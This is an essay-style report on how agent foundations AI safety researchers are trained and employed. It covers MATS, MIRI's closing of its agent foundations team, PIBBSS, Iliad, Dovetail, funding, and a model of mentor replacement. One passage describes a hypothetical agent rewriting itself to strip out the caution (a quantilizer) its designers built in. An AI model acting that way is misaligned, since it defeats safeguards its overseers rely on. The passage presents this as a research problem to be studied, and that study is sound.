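There is less evidence about where new researchers ended up. Fewer than half of the alumni approached for MATS's 2024 survey replied, so it leaves out about 85 careers. Kidd separately reported that spring that 3.7% of surveyed alumni worked on making AI more capable. He also mentioned two alumni at the UK's AI safety institute and two, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who were exploring technical governance at MIRI. Barnett had previously worked there on what Kidd called empirical agent foundations, so he is a documented case of a researcher changing subject at about the time his employer did.

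### MIRI gives up agent foundations

In 2013, MIRI made agent foundations its main focus, alongside helping the new field of alignment get started. It moved to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020, and in 2024 it announced that policy and communications had become its top focus. The agent foundations team therefore worked for years at an organization that had other priorities.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, whose researchers would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI praised their work but no longer expected it to produce significant results in the time available. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money while MIRI handled its finances, but decided to separate completely. A MIRI employee later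 explained that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the work existed.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in August that MIRI had "eliminated" it and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski 2024). Discussions about the decision, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had no funding yet and had set up a page where people could support him directly. Seeing an established researcher ask the public for donations can't have encouraged people who were deciding what to train in during 2024. Two years later, Demski was leading MATS's agent foundations stream.

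Readers of the newsletter disagreed about the decision. One found it puzzling because MIRI was now campaigning for a pause in AI development, and a pause is meant to give time for other work, presumably including research like this. Another had drafted an open letter against the move but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought that as an independent organization the team could raise money and set its agenda freely, instead of depending on leaders who weren't hopeful about its work.

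That argument depended on somebody funding the new organization. According to someone involved, a group called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only small amounts. That person expected the researchers to end up applying for money individually. Another reader complained that agent foundations still had no institutional home.

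MIRI's decision to close the team was mainly a judgment about time, and doesn't show that the team's work was poor. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The closure can't explain the fall in agent foundations mentors at MATS, which came a year earlier, but it removed some of the few paid jobs that trainees in the subject could have aimed for.

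### Who hires theorists now

Resolution has since begun employing agent foundations researchers. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced a group consisting of himself, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team by creating new theory for understanding minds. Gillen had worked at MIRI in the same line of research as Barnett, so the team brings people affected by MIRI's changes back into paid work. Resolution also employs David Africa, whose MATS stream covers personas and character training, so agent foundations and persona work now share an employer.

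The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later, so someone finishing a fellowship would have to wait or find another way to gain experience. The Alignment Research Center is more accessible to mathematicians because it takes people on through its MATS stream, but it works on explaining neural networks.

Empirical researchers also face demanding employers. MATS reported in late 2025 that the most advanced AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting safety measures into products. They fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers, so fellowship graduates have difficulty getting them. For technical safety jobs more generally, employers wanted people who could navigate large codebases and coordinate across teams. Almost all employers lacked time to train junior staff.

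Experimenters have more ways to become known than theorists do. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships in which their own researchers can watch a candidate work for months before deciding whether to offer a job. These months are valuable because employers trust direct experience of a candidate's work. Theorists have a handful of streams and, eventually, internships at Resolution. Even if both markets reject the same share of applicants, theorists have fewer chances to earn references that get people hired.

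### What funders paid for

Kidd wrote of MATS's Summer 2023 cohort that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors. He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for more varied funding so it could support more speculative research. He described MATS as mainly a program for prosaic alignment, with other agendas included mostly as a hedge, and thought that projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value.

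The following year, MATS explained that funders' enthusiasm for a cohort's mentors also affected how many trainees it could afford. Suppose it must choose between two mentors, a theorist and an experimenter, who would each take two trainees, and choosing the experimenter would persuade a funder to pay for four more places elsewhere in the program. Its leaders might choose the experimenter even if they thought the theorist's research was slightly better.

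In Winter 2023–24, MATS treated a grant from an outside funder such as the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy as an important sign that a trainee deserved an extension after the main program. It accepted 36 of the 50 trainees who applied to continue. Without knowing the applicants' research areas, we can't tell whether theorists were accepted less often.

This can explain only part of the 2023 fall in theorists. In the same discussion, MATS said that it had turned away only about two people who had offered to mentor, despite a broad call. Six theorists in the broad sense had dropped off the list between the winter and the summer, so MATS can have rejected at most about two of them. The rest presumably never applied, and some of them may have expected to be turned down or had lost their own funding.

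By 2024 Kidd thought the largest funders were moving away from both agent foundations and interpretability. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* he described a turn toward applied research and basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations, but gave no figures for the trend. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a program that helps academics from other fields move into AI safety, partly because he thought private donors were better placed to support speculative work. He worried that PIBBSS was moving toward mainstream interpretability, though he acknowledged that this might bring it more funding opportunities. He therefore seems to have thought interpretability was still easier to fund than unconventional theory, even if funders had become less interested in it.

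Nora Ammann, who had recently stepped down as head of PIBBSS, gave a different reason for its move toward experiments. She was dissatisfied with the research from its first two years and had come to think that theorists often lose their way without experiments to test their ideas. She remained optimistic about theory and wanted only about 10% to 15% of each cohort to work on experimental machine learning. Money therefore doesn't fully explain the change, since she would have wanted it anyway.

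Signs of a recovery since 2025 have come more from employers and programs than from large funders. Resolution has a new agent foundations team, MATS has a Theory track, and many organizations expect to value Connectors more. MATS's late-2025 account also suggests that training people who set new research agendas may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones, which is nearly the opposite of what funders had told MATS the year before. But MATS doesn't attribute this idea to funders, who could act on it without supporting agent foundations, because an experimenter with a new method can also set an agenda.

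## Programs that still train agent foundations researchers

Outside MATS, three programs recruited people in 2026 for agent foundations or closely related mathematics. PIBBSS is the oldest, and its first cohort met in 2022. Dovetail and Iliad started training people after most agent foundations mentors had left MATS, and both select mainly for mathematical ability.

### PIBBSS's first two cohorts

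The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) gives about three months of support to people with PhDs or similar experience in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, and pairs most of them with an AI safety researcher. It looks for fellows who know a subject their mentor doesn't, whereas MATS chooses trainees to fit a mentor's agenda. The organization that runs the fellowship, formerly also called PIBBSS, is now Principles of Intelligence. It lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders.

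The first cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS counted about five fellows in agent foundations, five working on conceptual questions about AI built by current methods, and four studying complex adaptive systems. Two worked on digital minds or brain-inspired AI, two on the ethics of machine learning, and two on experiments.

PIBBSS judged that the first three groups made the most consistent progress. Fellows who tried to apply, for example, evolutionary theory to deep learning had a harder time because they had to invent much of the vocabulary. Those who succeeded mostly knew some machine learning already, and PIBBSS planned to teach more of it the next year. PIBBSS was also unhappy that the cohort had written up so little of its research in a form other people could read.

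PIBBSS's 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. According to its *Retrospective* (2024), the fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than the first cohort. At least six worked on the theory of agency. Martín Soto, who later joined Constellation's Astra Fellowship, looked for a decision procedure that would satisfy a list of desirable properties. He found an algorithm that had many of them but lacked some important ones, and he mapped which properties conflict.

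Cecilia Wood studied agents that can rewrite their own goals or decision procedures. One question was whether an agent that started out cautious would stay that way. For example, an agent might give each of its 100 possible plans a different score from 1 to 100. A cautious design called a quantilizer picks at random from the best ten, so it averages 95.5. If the agent rewrote itself to always take the top plan, it would score 100. By its own scores, the agent has a reason to remove the caution its designers gave it, so a theory of safe agents has to explain when such a design would survive.

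At least three other fellows ran experiments on language models. Eleni Angelou tested how easily prompts could steer them, and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier tested whether the models could recognize their own writing. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for abilities that appear in groups of models but not in single ones. Another fellow, Nischal Mainali, applied geometric methods from neuroscience to interpretability.

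That puts empirical work at 17% to 22% or more of the 2023 cohort, up from about 10% the year before, while agent foundations rose from a quarter to at least a third. These shares are based on short project descriptions, and some projects were mixed. Angelou's experiments, for example, led to a mostly philosophical overview of how to study language models. Still, by the summer of 2023 PIBBSS was training more experimenters and had not cut back on theory.

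### The argument over its direction

In the second half of 2023, PIBBSS began moving toward more concrete research directions that its leaders believed in, and in January 2024 it took on several full-time research affiliates. After these changes, Kidd described his worry about mainstream interpretability in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He wanted the field to have a home for "weird ideas" and thought PIBBSS was the best candidate.

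In the discussion below his post, Ammann said she thought a few experimenters improved conversation in the cohort. Her target for experimental machine learning was 10% to 15%, and above 20% she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential. MATS already served experimenters. A PIBBSS mentor who worked on interpretability argued for 10% to 20%, with half of those fellows in interpretability. He added that PIBBSS might take people with unusual backgrounds whom MATS would turn down.

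In a cohort of 20, these proposals would mean two to four empirical fellows. The 2023 cohort was already at the upper end of that range, so Ammann's target would have kept the number steady or slightly reduced it.

Lucas Teixeira, who had taken over as research director, replied that PIBBSS still focused on new concepts, free from pressure for short-term applications. He called the changes "updates to the founding vision". But he said he preferred quick feedback from today's deep learning systems to the older route from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. His preference most clearly affected the choice of affiliates. It had less effect on the fellowship, where applicants went through a selection committee and mentors made the final decisions. He also thought MIRI's recent change of direction was a reason for PIBBSS to host research he wouldn't have picked himself.

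One commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether PIBBSS would admit someone like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, since none of them seemed to have relied on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira said it would, but he thought Carnot and Shannon had probably benefited from the industrial technology around them.

Kidd and Teixeira could both have been right if the affiliate program moved toward current AI systems while the fellowship stayed broad. The evidence from later fellowship cohorts fits that reading, but it is thin. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a project by Aron Vallinder, a fellow in a track that the foundation supports. He studied whether norms of cooperation evolve among language-model agents that play economic games. The project was an experiment on language models, but it was far from mainstream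 interpretability and took its central idea, cultural evolution, from the study of human societies.

In Vanessa Kosoy's case, the teaching moved from MATS to a specialist program. Kosoy, a former MATS mentor, offered to supervise fellows on her mathematical agenda in that program's summer 2026 cohort.

That summer's cohort met in London. PIBBSS (2026) then announced its first winter cohort, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It invites applicants from fields including mathematics, physics, philosophy, political theory, linguistics and media studies. PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni, 38 of them from its first two cohorts. If that total excludes the summer 2026 fellows, about 35 people took part in 2024 and 2025 together, or 17 or 18 a year. The fellowship therefore seems to have stayed about the same size for four years, while MATS roughly quadrupled the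 size of its cohorts and then doubled its yearly places by adding the winter program.

### Reverse MATS

In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott took the value of the research for granted and discussed how the field could grow. They considered what someone could do for it with two capable full-time staff and $500,000. They used "agent foundations" to cover more than MIRI's older work in logic and decision theory, and all three wanted many specific research bets from different disciplines.

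MacDermott's answer was a program he called Reverse MATS. He saw many junior people who had read a lot about alignment but had no mentor, and many experienced academics who worked in fields that might be relevant but knew nothing about alignment. Because senior academics were unlikely to enroll in a program like MATS, he proposed sending a junior alignment person to work with an academic, perhaps as a research assistant, and look together for a connection between the academic's field and alignment.

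If the academic is an information theorist, she knows the mathematics, and her assistant knows the problem and the mistakes newcomers make. MacDermott gave the example of assuming that a trained model's goal must be the signal used to train it. An outsider working alone could build a research program on that assumption, but the assistant would point out the error in the first week. If they found a promising connection, the field would gain a new agenda and a senior researcher to lead it.

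MacDermott originally called the idea Anti-MATS, and renamed it after people who saw only the heading thought one of the speakers opposed MATS.

Ammann agreed that expertise was going unused but doubted that junior assistants should be the "central pillar" of a solution. She was more concerned with how senior researchers would hear about the program and why they would join. She thought workshops, conferences and personal contacts would work better than open applications. She had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to AI risk. Gietelink Oldenziel thought ideas would attract academics more than money, and that academics would take up a problem only if they found it tractable, interesting and suited to methods they already had.

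No program built the reversed arrangement as MacDermott described it. After its first cohort, PIBBSS listed a similar idea, pairing fellows with junior AI researchers, as one way to use less of the mentors' time. It later ran a joint program with Iliad that recruited the kind of people MacDermott had in mind. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) offered researchers in mathematics and physics six weeks of work toward a research proposal and $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. But they worked with established mentors, so the junior alignment people had no role.

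In some PIBBSS pairings, the mentor probably also learns from the fellow. One mentor in 2023 reported getting pages of useful mathematics and philosophy from a fellow every week while giving very little guidance.

### Iliad's course and fellowship

The dialogue also included a suggestion for a course in agent foundations, broadly defined, to show academics that the subject had intellectual substance. Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, now teaches something close to it. Iliad also runs a conference series, with a meeting scheduled for Berkeley in August 2026, and is setting up an alignment journal. That could help with the lack of a venue devoted mainly to basic research, a problem PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship lead raised in a comment on Kidd's post.

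Iliad's *Announcing*, the first call for its two training programs, presents them as successors to the PIBBSS residency. One is the Iliad Intensive, a full-time course that usually lasts four weeks. The April 2026 version had 20 one-day modules, with more mathematics and less coding than a comparable course for research engineers. One module covered agent foundations, and four covered the related subjects of reinforcement learning, idealized agents, reward learning and world models. The other 15 covered alignment in general, learning theory, interpretability and safety guarantees.

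The April course admitted 16 of its 40 applicants, or 40%, compared with about 6% for MATS that summer. An Iliad organizer told one prospective applicant, who had taken calculus and probability and taught himself linear algebra and real analysis, that he would probably have got in. The program was new and Iliad had announced it only shortly before the deadline, which may explain the small number of applicants. By the summer, Iliad was adding fellowship cohorts, citing the number and quality of its applicants.

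Iliad planned six Intensives for 2026 and may raise cohort sizes to 30 or more. Students get a $5,000 allowance for travel and housing. A student might spend only a day on agent foundations, so the course introduces the subject but can't replace months with a mentor.

The Iliad Fellowship comes closer to training agent foundations researchers. The first cohort, run with Principles of Intelligence, was due to work in London from June to August 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) set out a second cohort for September to December, with an allowance of $6,000 a month and selection based on estimated mathematical strength. Iliad (2026) then added three more cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting in October, November and December. The subjects on offer that autumn include causality, abstraction and the geometry of neural networks, so only some fellows will work on agent foundations.

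Iliad said it wanted the extra cohorts because "timelines are short", meaning it expects very powerful AI soon. MIRI had closed its agent foundations team partly because of a similar belief, but Iliad concluded that people should start sooner.

### Dovetail and the smallest programs

Dovetail is the only one of the three devoted entirely to agent foundations. It grew out of *Work with me on agent foundations*, a call by Alex Altair, an independent researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He received 14 applications in autumn 2024 and accepted three people. A fourth continued from his earlier project at AI Safety Camp. He paid them $25 an hour, mostly for part-time work, from a $60,000 grant.

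After about three months the fellows had written four explanatory posts, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair attributed the lack of papers mainly to the subject. An experimenter can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a paper in three months, even if the result is a surprise. His fellows needed most of that time to learn the background, as his AI Safety Camp team had, so he extended their fellowships by four months. He also partly blamed himself, because each fellow had a separate project and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four.

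Dovetail's next round was longer and better funded, with a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. It also had a second leader, Alfred Harwood. It sought about four to six people, paid at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. They would start with ten weeks, and some would stay for a year (Dovetail, 2025).

One project Dovetail suggested concerns world models. Jonathan Richens and colleagues had proved that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. For example, an agent could be asked to bet, for different values of *k*, on whether 100 pulls of an unreliable lever will open a door at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If it always bets well, it will switch sides near the lever's true success rate. An agent that switches at about 30 reveals that the lever works about 30%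 of the time, even if nobody can find that number inside it. Dovetail wanted someone to prove a similar result for a more plausible set of goals. A fellow who joined in November 2025 was working on extending this research.

Dovetail recruited again in 2026. *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a notice on an effective altruism opportunities board, advertised ten weeks of work on agent foundations and world models for UK residents, starting by June 1.

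It is harder to tell whether AI Safety Camp and the internships at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, still train agent foundations researchers. The clearest example at the camp is Altair's project, which took place before the autumn of 2024 and doesn't show that the camp offers such training now. None of the ten mentors on CHAI's undated list names agent foundations as a field, but Mark Bedaywi works on machines with mathematical guarantees of cooperation, and Cameron Allen studies the computations that make agency possible. Several others combine theory with experiments. An intern could learn a good deal of relevant theory, depending on the mentor.

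| Program | Latest intake announced | Length | Support for trainees | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS Fellowship | November 2026 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, accommodation and workday meals | About 20 |
| Iliad Fellowship | December 2026 | 14 weeks | Fully funded; $6,000 a month in the September cohort | – |
| Iliad Intensive | November 2026 | 4 weeks | $5,000 in total | 16 in April 2026 |
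| Dovetail | June 2026 | 10 weeks | £36,000 a year, pro rata | 4 to 6 planned in 2025 |

### How many places there were in 2022 and 2026

The programs publish enough information for a rough estimate of the number of agent foundations places. A count of only mentored research places excludes the Iliad Intensive. MATS's Winter 2022–23 cohort counts toward 2022.

MATS listed one agent foundations mentor in Summer 2022 and five that winter. If each mentor took two trainees, there were 12 places. If each took the average number for their cohort, there were about 21 places, four in the summer and 17 in the winter. PIBBSS adds five places.

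For 2026, MATS had one agent foundations stream in the summer, one in the autumn and none on the provisional winter list. The estimate is based on two to five trainees per stream. Five is about the number of agent foundations trainees that Kidd's percentages imply for Winter 2023–24, when Kosoy was the only mentor who fit the narrow definition. The range for Dovetail is based on an intake like the one it planned in 2025. PIBBSS's two cohorts have about 40 places. Agent foundations trainees would fill four of them if their share were a tenth, and about 13 if it were a third, as in 2023.

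| Program | Agent foundations places, 2022 | Agent foundations places, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12–21 | 4–10 |
| PIBBSS | 5 | 4–13 |
| Dovetail | 0 | 4–6 |
| Iliad Fellowship | 0 | Not estimated |
| Total counted | 17–26 | 12–29 |

The two totals overlap too much to show whether places rose or fell. Iliad could change that comparison, because its five fellowship cohorts would add ten places in 2026 if each had ten people and a fifth of all fellows worked on agent foundations. The 2022 total leaves out AI Safety Camp, CHAI and people who studied on individual grants.

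The distribution of places across programs changed much more clearly. MATS had between 70% and 80% of the counted places in 2022 and about a third in 2026, at both the low and high ends of the range. Agent foundations training therefore shrank inside MATS, and specialist programs made up much or all of the loss. Nobody seems to have planned this shift. Iliad and Dovetail grew from their founders' own projects, and PIBBSS was already running before the decline at MATS.

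Under a broader definition, theory probably grew, although much of it is now about neural networks. In 2022 MATS listed 12 mentors across its two cohorts who were theorists in this broader sense, which implies 24 to 43 places by the same method. The 11 PIBBSS fellows in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds bring the total to 35 to 54. In 2026 MATS had about 11 such streams over three cohorts, for 22 to 55 places. PIBBSS would add 22 if its 2022 mix still held, and Dovetail four to six, for a total of 48 to 83 before counting Iliad.

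Specialist programs don't support trainees financially quite as well as MATS does. MATS paid $15,000 plus housing and meals in Summer 2026. PIBBSS pays about $9,000 plus accommodation for three months, and its fellows are mostly PhD students and postdocs who could earn more elsewhere. Iliad's monthly allowance is higher, but fellows pay their rent from it.

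## How many theorists the programs can replace

The number of training places shows how many people start in theory each year. For the field to keep teaching theory, enough of them must later become mentors to replace the current mentors who leave.

### Replacing the mentors who leave

Suppose the field has *M* theory mentors, and each trains *k* people a year. A share *p* of the trainees stay in theory, and a share *q* of those who stay become mentors. Each year a share *a* of the existing mentors stop. Next year's number of mentors is then

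*M* × (1 − *a* + *kpq*)

The product *kpq* is the number of future mentors that one mentor trains in a year. The number of mentors stays constant when *kpq* = *a*, because new mentors then arrive as fast as old ones leave.

Published figures partly support a value for *k*. In Winter 2024–25 the agency track had ten trainees and six mentors. If the same six mentors took ten trainees in each of two cohorts a year, *k* would be 20/6, or about 3.3. The values of *p*, *q* and *a* are assumptions. Let *q* be 0.2 and *a* be 0.15, so a mentor stays between six and seven years on average.

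If *p* is 0.3, one of each mentor's 3.3 yearly trainees stays in theory, and one in five of those becomes a mentor. *kpq* is then 0.2, which is above 0.15, so the stock grows by 5% a year. If *p* is 0.1, *kpq* is about 0.07 and the stock shrinks by 8% a year, which would halve it in about eight years. The stock stays constant if *p* is 0.225.

| *k* | *p* | *q* | *a* | Change per year | Six mentors after ten years |
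|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 30% | 20% | 15% | +5% | 9.8 |
| 3.3 | 22.5% | 20% | 15% | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 20% | 15% | −8% | 2.5 |
| 3.3 | 30% | 20% | 25% | −5% | 3.6 |
| 5.0 | 10% | 20% | 15% | −5% | 3.6 |

The last row reflects MATS's move to three fellowships a year in 2026. If the same six mentors took ten trainees between them each time, *k* would rise to 5 and the break-even value of *p* would fall to 15%. But mentors don't have to take part in every cohort, and a mentor who skips one in three still trains about 3.3 people a year.

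*k* also depends on who counts as a mentor. If the field had 12 theorists able to mentor and only six took trainees, the average across all 12 would be 1.7 trainees, and 45% of trainees would have to stay in theory to keep the number of theorists constant.

The formula leaves out new mentors who come from outside the programs, for example from university departments. In the shrinking case, where *p* is 0.1, a group of six mentors loses a net half a mentor each year, so one outside recruit every two years would keep its size steady. PIBBSS recruits people who already have research careers, so a few successes there could add as many mentors as a large increase in the number of MATS trainees who stay in theory.

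MATS had also turned down more than half of the people who applied to mentor in agency, so that winter it could have replaced several departing mentors at once by accepting applicants it had rated lower. While such a reserve lasts, the number of places limits the program more than the supply of mentors does.

Averages are less useful when there are very few mentors. If each mentor has a 15% chance of leaving in any year and nobody replaces those who leave, the chance that all of them are gone after five years is about 3% with six mentors and 56% with one. With about one agent foundations mentor per cohort, MATS could lose its training in the subject if one person changed jobs, whatever the long-run rates are.

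### Waiting for trainees to become mentors

People can rarely mentor as soon as they finish a fellowship. Suppose a trainee needs *d* more years of experience than the simple formula allows. New mentors then come from the people trained *d* years earlier:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*M*ₜ + *kpq* *M*ₜ₋*d*

The break-even condition is still *kpq* = *a*, because with a constant number of mentors, earlier intakes were as large as today's. Three extra years of delay slow both growth and decline. The growing stock in the example increases by about 3.2% a year instead of 5%, so it takes 22 years to double instead of 14. The shrinking stock falls by about 6.8% a year instead of 8.3%, because the new mentors come from earlier, larger intakes.

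The delay hurts a new program most, because it has no earlier trainees to draw on. If six mentors started one under the assumptions that gave 5% growth, only 3.7 of them would be left after three years. Their trainees would then begin to arrive, but the number of mentors would not return to six until the fourteenth year. A funder who reviewed the program after five years would see a decline, even though the program would later grow.

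The delay can also hide a real decline. On these assumptions, people who trained in 2023 would begin mentoring in 2027, so any shortage caused by MATS losing theory mentors in 2023 would only be starting to appear.

Trainees may also leave theory before they are ready to mentor, which in this example takes four years. Suppose 30% are still in theory a year after the program, and a tenth of those remaining leave in each of the next three years. Only about 22% would be left by then, just under the break-even value. A survey one year after the program would suggest that the number of theorists was growing when it was slowly shrinking.

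### How long training takes

In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd wrote that Connectors, who link theory to experiments, often take years to develop and that MATS was "far from the ideal training ground" for them. MATS then lasted 10 weeks, or about six months with an optional four-month extension, and he thought 12 to 24 months would be ideal. He added that its curriculum and milestones mostly built scientific and engineering skills, with less attention to coming up with research ideas, carrying knowledge between disciplines and spotting gaps in a field.

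Kidd's estimate is probably not too long for agent foundations researchers either, since coming up with ideas matters at least as much for people who produce only new theory. Dovetail also found that three months was too short for its first fellows.

MATS has since narrowed the gap in training time by offering longer extensions. A trainee can now spend roughly 8 to 15 months in the program, and the longest stays reach the lower part of Kidd's range. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, about 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts were accepted. That figure covers all subjects, and trainees still need enough work to show after the first 10 to 12 weeks. MATS expects Theory trainees to produce something concrete by the end of the program, which can be a paper, a formal result or a conceptual write-up.

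In the model, each mentor trains fewer people when training takes longer. A mentor who can supervise three people at a time trains six a year if each stays six months, but two a year if each stays 18 months. To keep the stock of theory mentors steady when *a* = 0.15, one in 40 trainees must eventually become a theory mentor if training lasts six months, and about one in 13 if it lasts 18 months. The longer program would therefore have to make each trainee three times as likely to become a mentor. That seems possible if Kidd is right that short programs rarely produce Connectors, but nobody has compared the two program lengths.

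Ammann gave another reason for the wait. In the discussion under Kidd's post, she proposed rating ideas on a scale like the readiness levels engineers use to rate how close a technology is to use. At levels 1 to 3, an idea is mostly a promising thought. By levels 5 to 7, it has some early evidence behind it and is persuasive to other researchers on its own. She saw few places where people could quickly test and revise ideas at the lowest levels, and wanted PIBBSS to become one.

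This bears on *q* because a theorist usually needs an agenda that others can join before taking trainees. Ammann gave the example of Adam Shai, who now mentors at MATS. PIBBSS supported him while he developed an approach to interpretability based on computational mechanics, a theory of how systems store information about the past to predict the future. Ammann acknowledged that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to help him, so others could take much longer.

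### Records that could replace the assumptions

To measure *p*, programs would have to ask former theory trainees what kind of research they were doing, preferably one, three and five years after training. MATS publishes figures on whether alumni are still in the field at all. In a call posted to the DMANET mailing list in June 2026 (DMANET, 2026), MATS put that share at 80% for alumni who finished before 2025. If theory trainees stay in the field at that rate, a *p* of 30% means that three in eight of those who stay are still doing theory, and a *p* of 10% means that one in eight are.

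An analysis by MATS of its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 gives more detail, but it sorts respondents by employer and not by research subject, so it doesn't show how many work on theory. The survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they were disproportionately engaged and successful. The employer figures are also hard to use. For one cohort of 18 respondents, the table puts 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier AI developers, so either the categories overlap heavily or the figures contain errors.

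Of the survey respondents from the two latest cohorts, 40% and 33% had published something since the program, compared with 70% and 75% from the two cohorts before. The earlier cohorts had more time to publish, which probably explains part of the gap, and the gap would likely be wider for theorists. A survey taken soon after a program might not distinguish someone working slowly on a hard proof from someone who had given up.

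Measuring *q* would require matching alumni to later mentor lists and noting each person's subject, because alumni who mentor may not teach theory. Marius Hobbhahn, whom MATS describes as an alumnus and mentor, heads Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Thomas Larsen trained in agent foundations but now mentors in forecasting, so he counts as a loss to theory in the model.

Mentors' judgments give a rough idea of how many trainees could lead research. Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors in Winter 2023–24 thought about nine (16%) of the 56 trainees they evaluated could found a new AI safety research organization. Founding an organization is harder than mentoring in some ways, and most of these trainees were experimenters. But if *q* were 16%, the break-even value of *p* would rise to 28%, only two points below the optimistic assumption of 30%.

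Comparing successive mentor lists measures the departure rate *a* for a program better than for the field, because mentors who leave a list may still work in the subject. MATS lost four of its five agent foundations mentors in the year after Winter 2022–23, a departure rate of 80%, compared with the assumed 15%. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, MATS could not have replaced these mentors from its own trainees even if every trainee had stayed in theory.

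### Who is still working on theory

Later announcements show what some of the people who taught or learned theory did next. The table below includes those whose later work is public.

| Person | Earlier role in theory | Latest known work | Still in theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | MATS mentor | Offered to supervise PIBBSS fellows in 2026 | Yes |
| Abram Demski | MIRI's agent foundations team | Resolution; MATS mentor in 2026 | Yes |
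| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI's agent foundations team | Resolution | Yes |
| Jeremy Gillen | Researcher at MIRI | Resolution | Yes |
| Nate Soares | MATS mentor; MIRI leader | Other priorities at MIRI | No |
| Peter Barnett | Researcher at MIRI | Technical governance at MIRI in 2024 | No |
| Adam Shai | Supported by PIBBSS | MATS mentor | Yes, in the broad sense |
| Johannes Treutlein | Co-author of the forecasting paper | Stress-testing at Anthropic | No |
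| Thomas Larsen | MATS trainee | Forecasting; mentor at MATS and Astra | No |
| Martín Soto | PIBBSS fellow | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear |

Four of the six established researchers, listed in the first six rows, are still in theory. Only one of the other four is, and only in the broad sense. This isn't enough to conclude that the field as a whole is better at keeping theorists than at producing new ones. Three of the four who stayed are in the table because they joined the same team, and a former trainee who quietly continued in theory at a university would be easy to miss.

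The team at Resolution is an example of how a field can keep its theorists through a bad period. If nobody had paid Demski to continue after MIRI closed his team, the field could have lost an experienced mentor even if the training programs were doing well. Gillen lists three current projects for the Resolution team: understanding concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. The trust and legitimacy project is close to the subject of Demski's MATS stream, so trainees in that stream have been working on questions close to those of an active research program.

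People who trained at MATS have also helped renew theory in the broad sense. MATS lists Timaeus among the organizations its alumni co-founded, and Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in *Import AI 461* as an alignment theory startup. Clark also reported that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had joined to form Sequent, the nonprofit that later became Resolution.

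Resolution has far more money than the organizations that did theory before it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites theorists to apply for research posts and promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though without the equity that large AI developers offer. With this grant, Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has returned to theory after the turn away from it that Kidd described in 2024. Resolution is also using the money for experiments and investing heavily in automating research.

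In the model, well-paid posts should reduce *a* and raise *p*, since fewer people would have to leave theory to earn a living. At first, though, Resolution will mostly move theorists between employers, because it drew its staff from existing groups and its agent foundations team will not yet hire juniors. Theorists who take full-time jobs there might also have less time for a MATS stream. The number of working theorists could then stay steady while *k* fell, and the shortage of new mentors would appear several years later.

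Gillen says the team joined partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though he is unsure how much that will help. If it works, the same number of theorists could produce more results. Each result would still need someone able to judge whether it was the right one to prove, and the model counts these people rather than the results they produce.

### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

Published research is another way to see whether the stock of theorists is holding steady. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It is mainly about how little AI safety research deals with racial harm. To study this, it sorted safety papers into 19 subjects, including agent foundations.

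Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the number of papers on other subjects grew, not because work on agent foundations nearly stopped.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations, share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations, papers | 6 | 8 |

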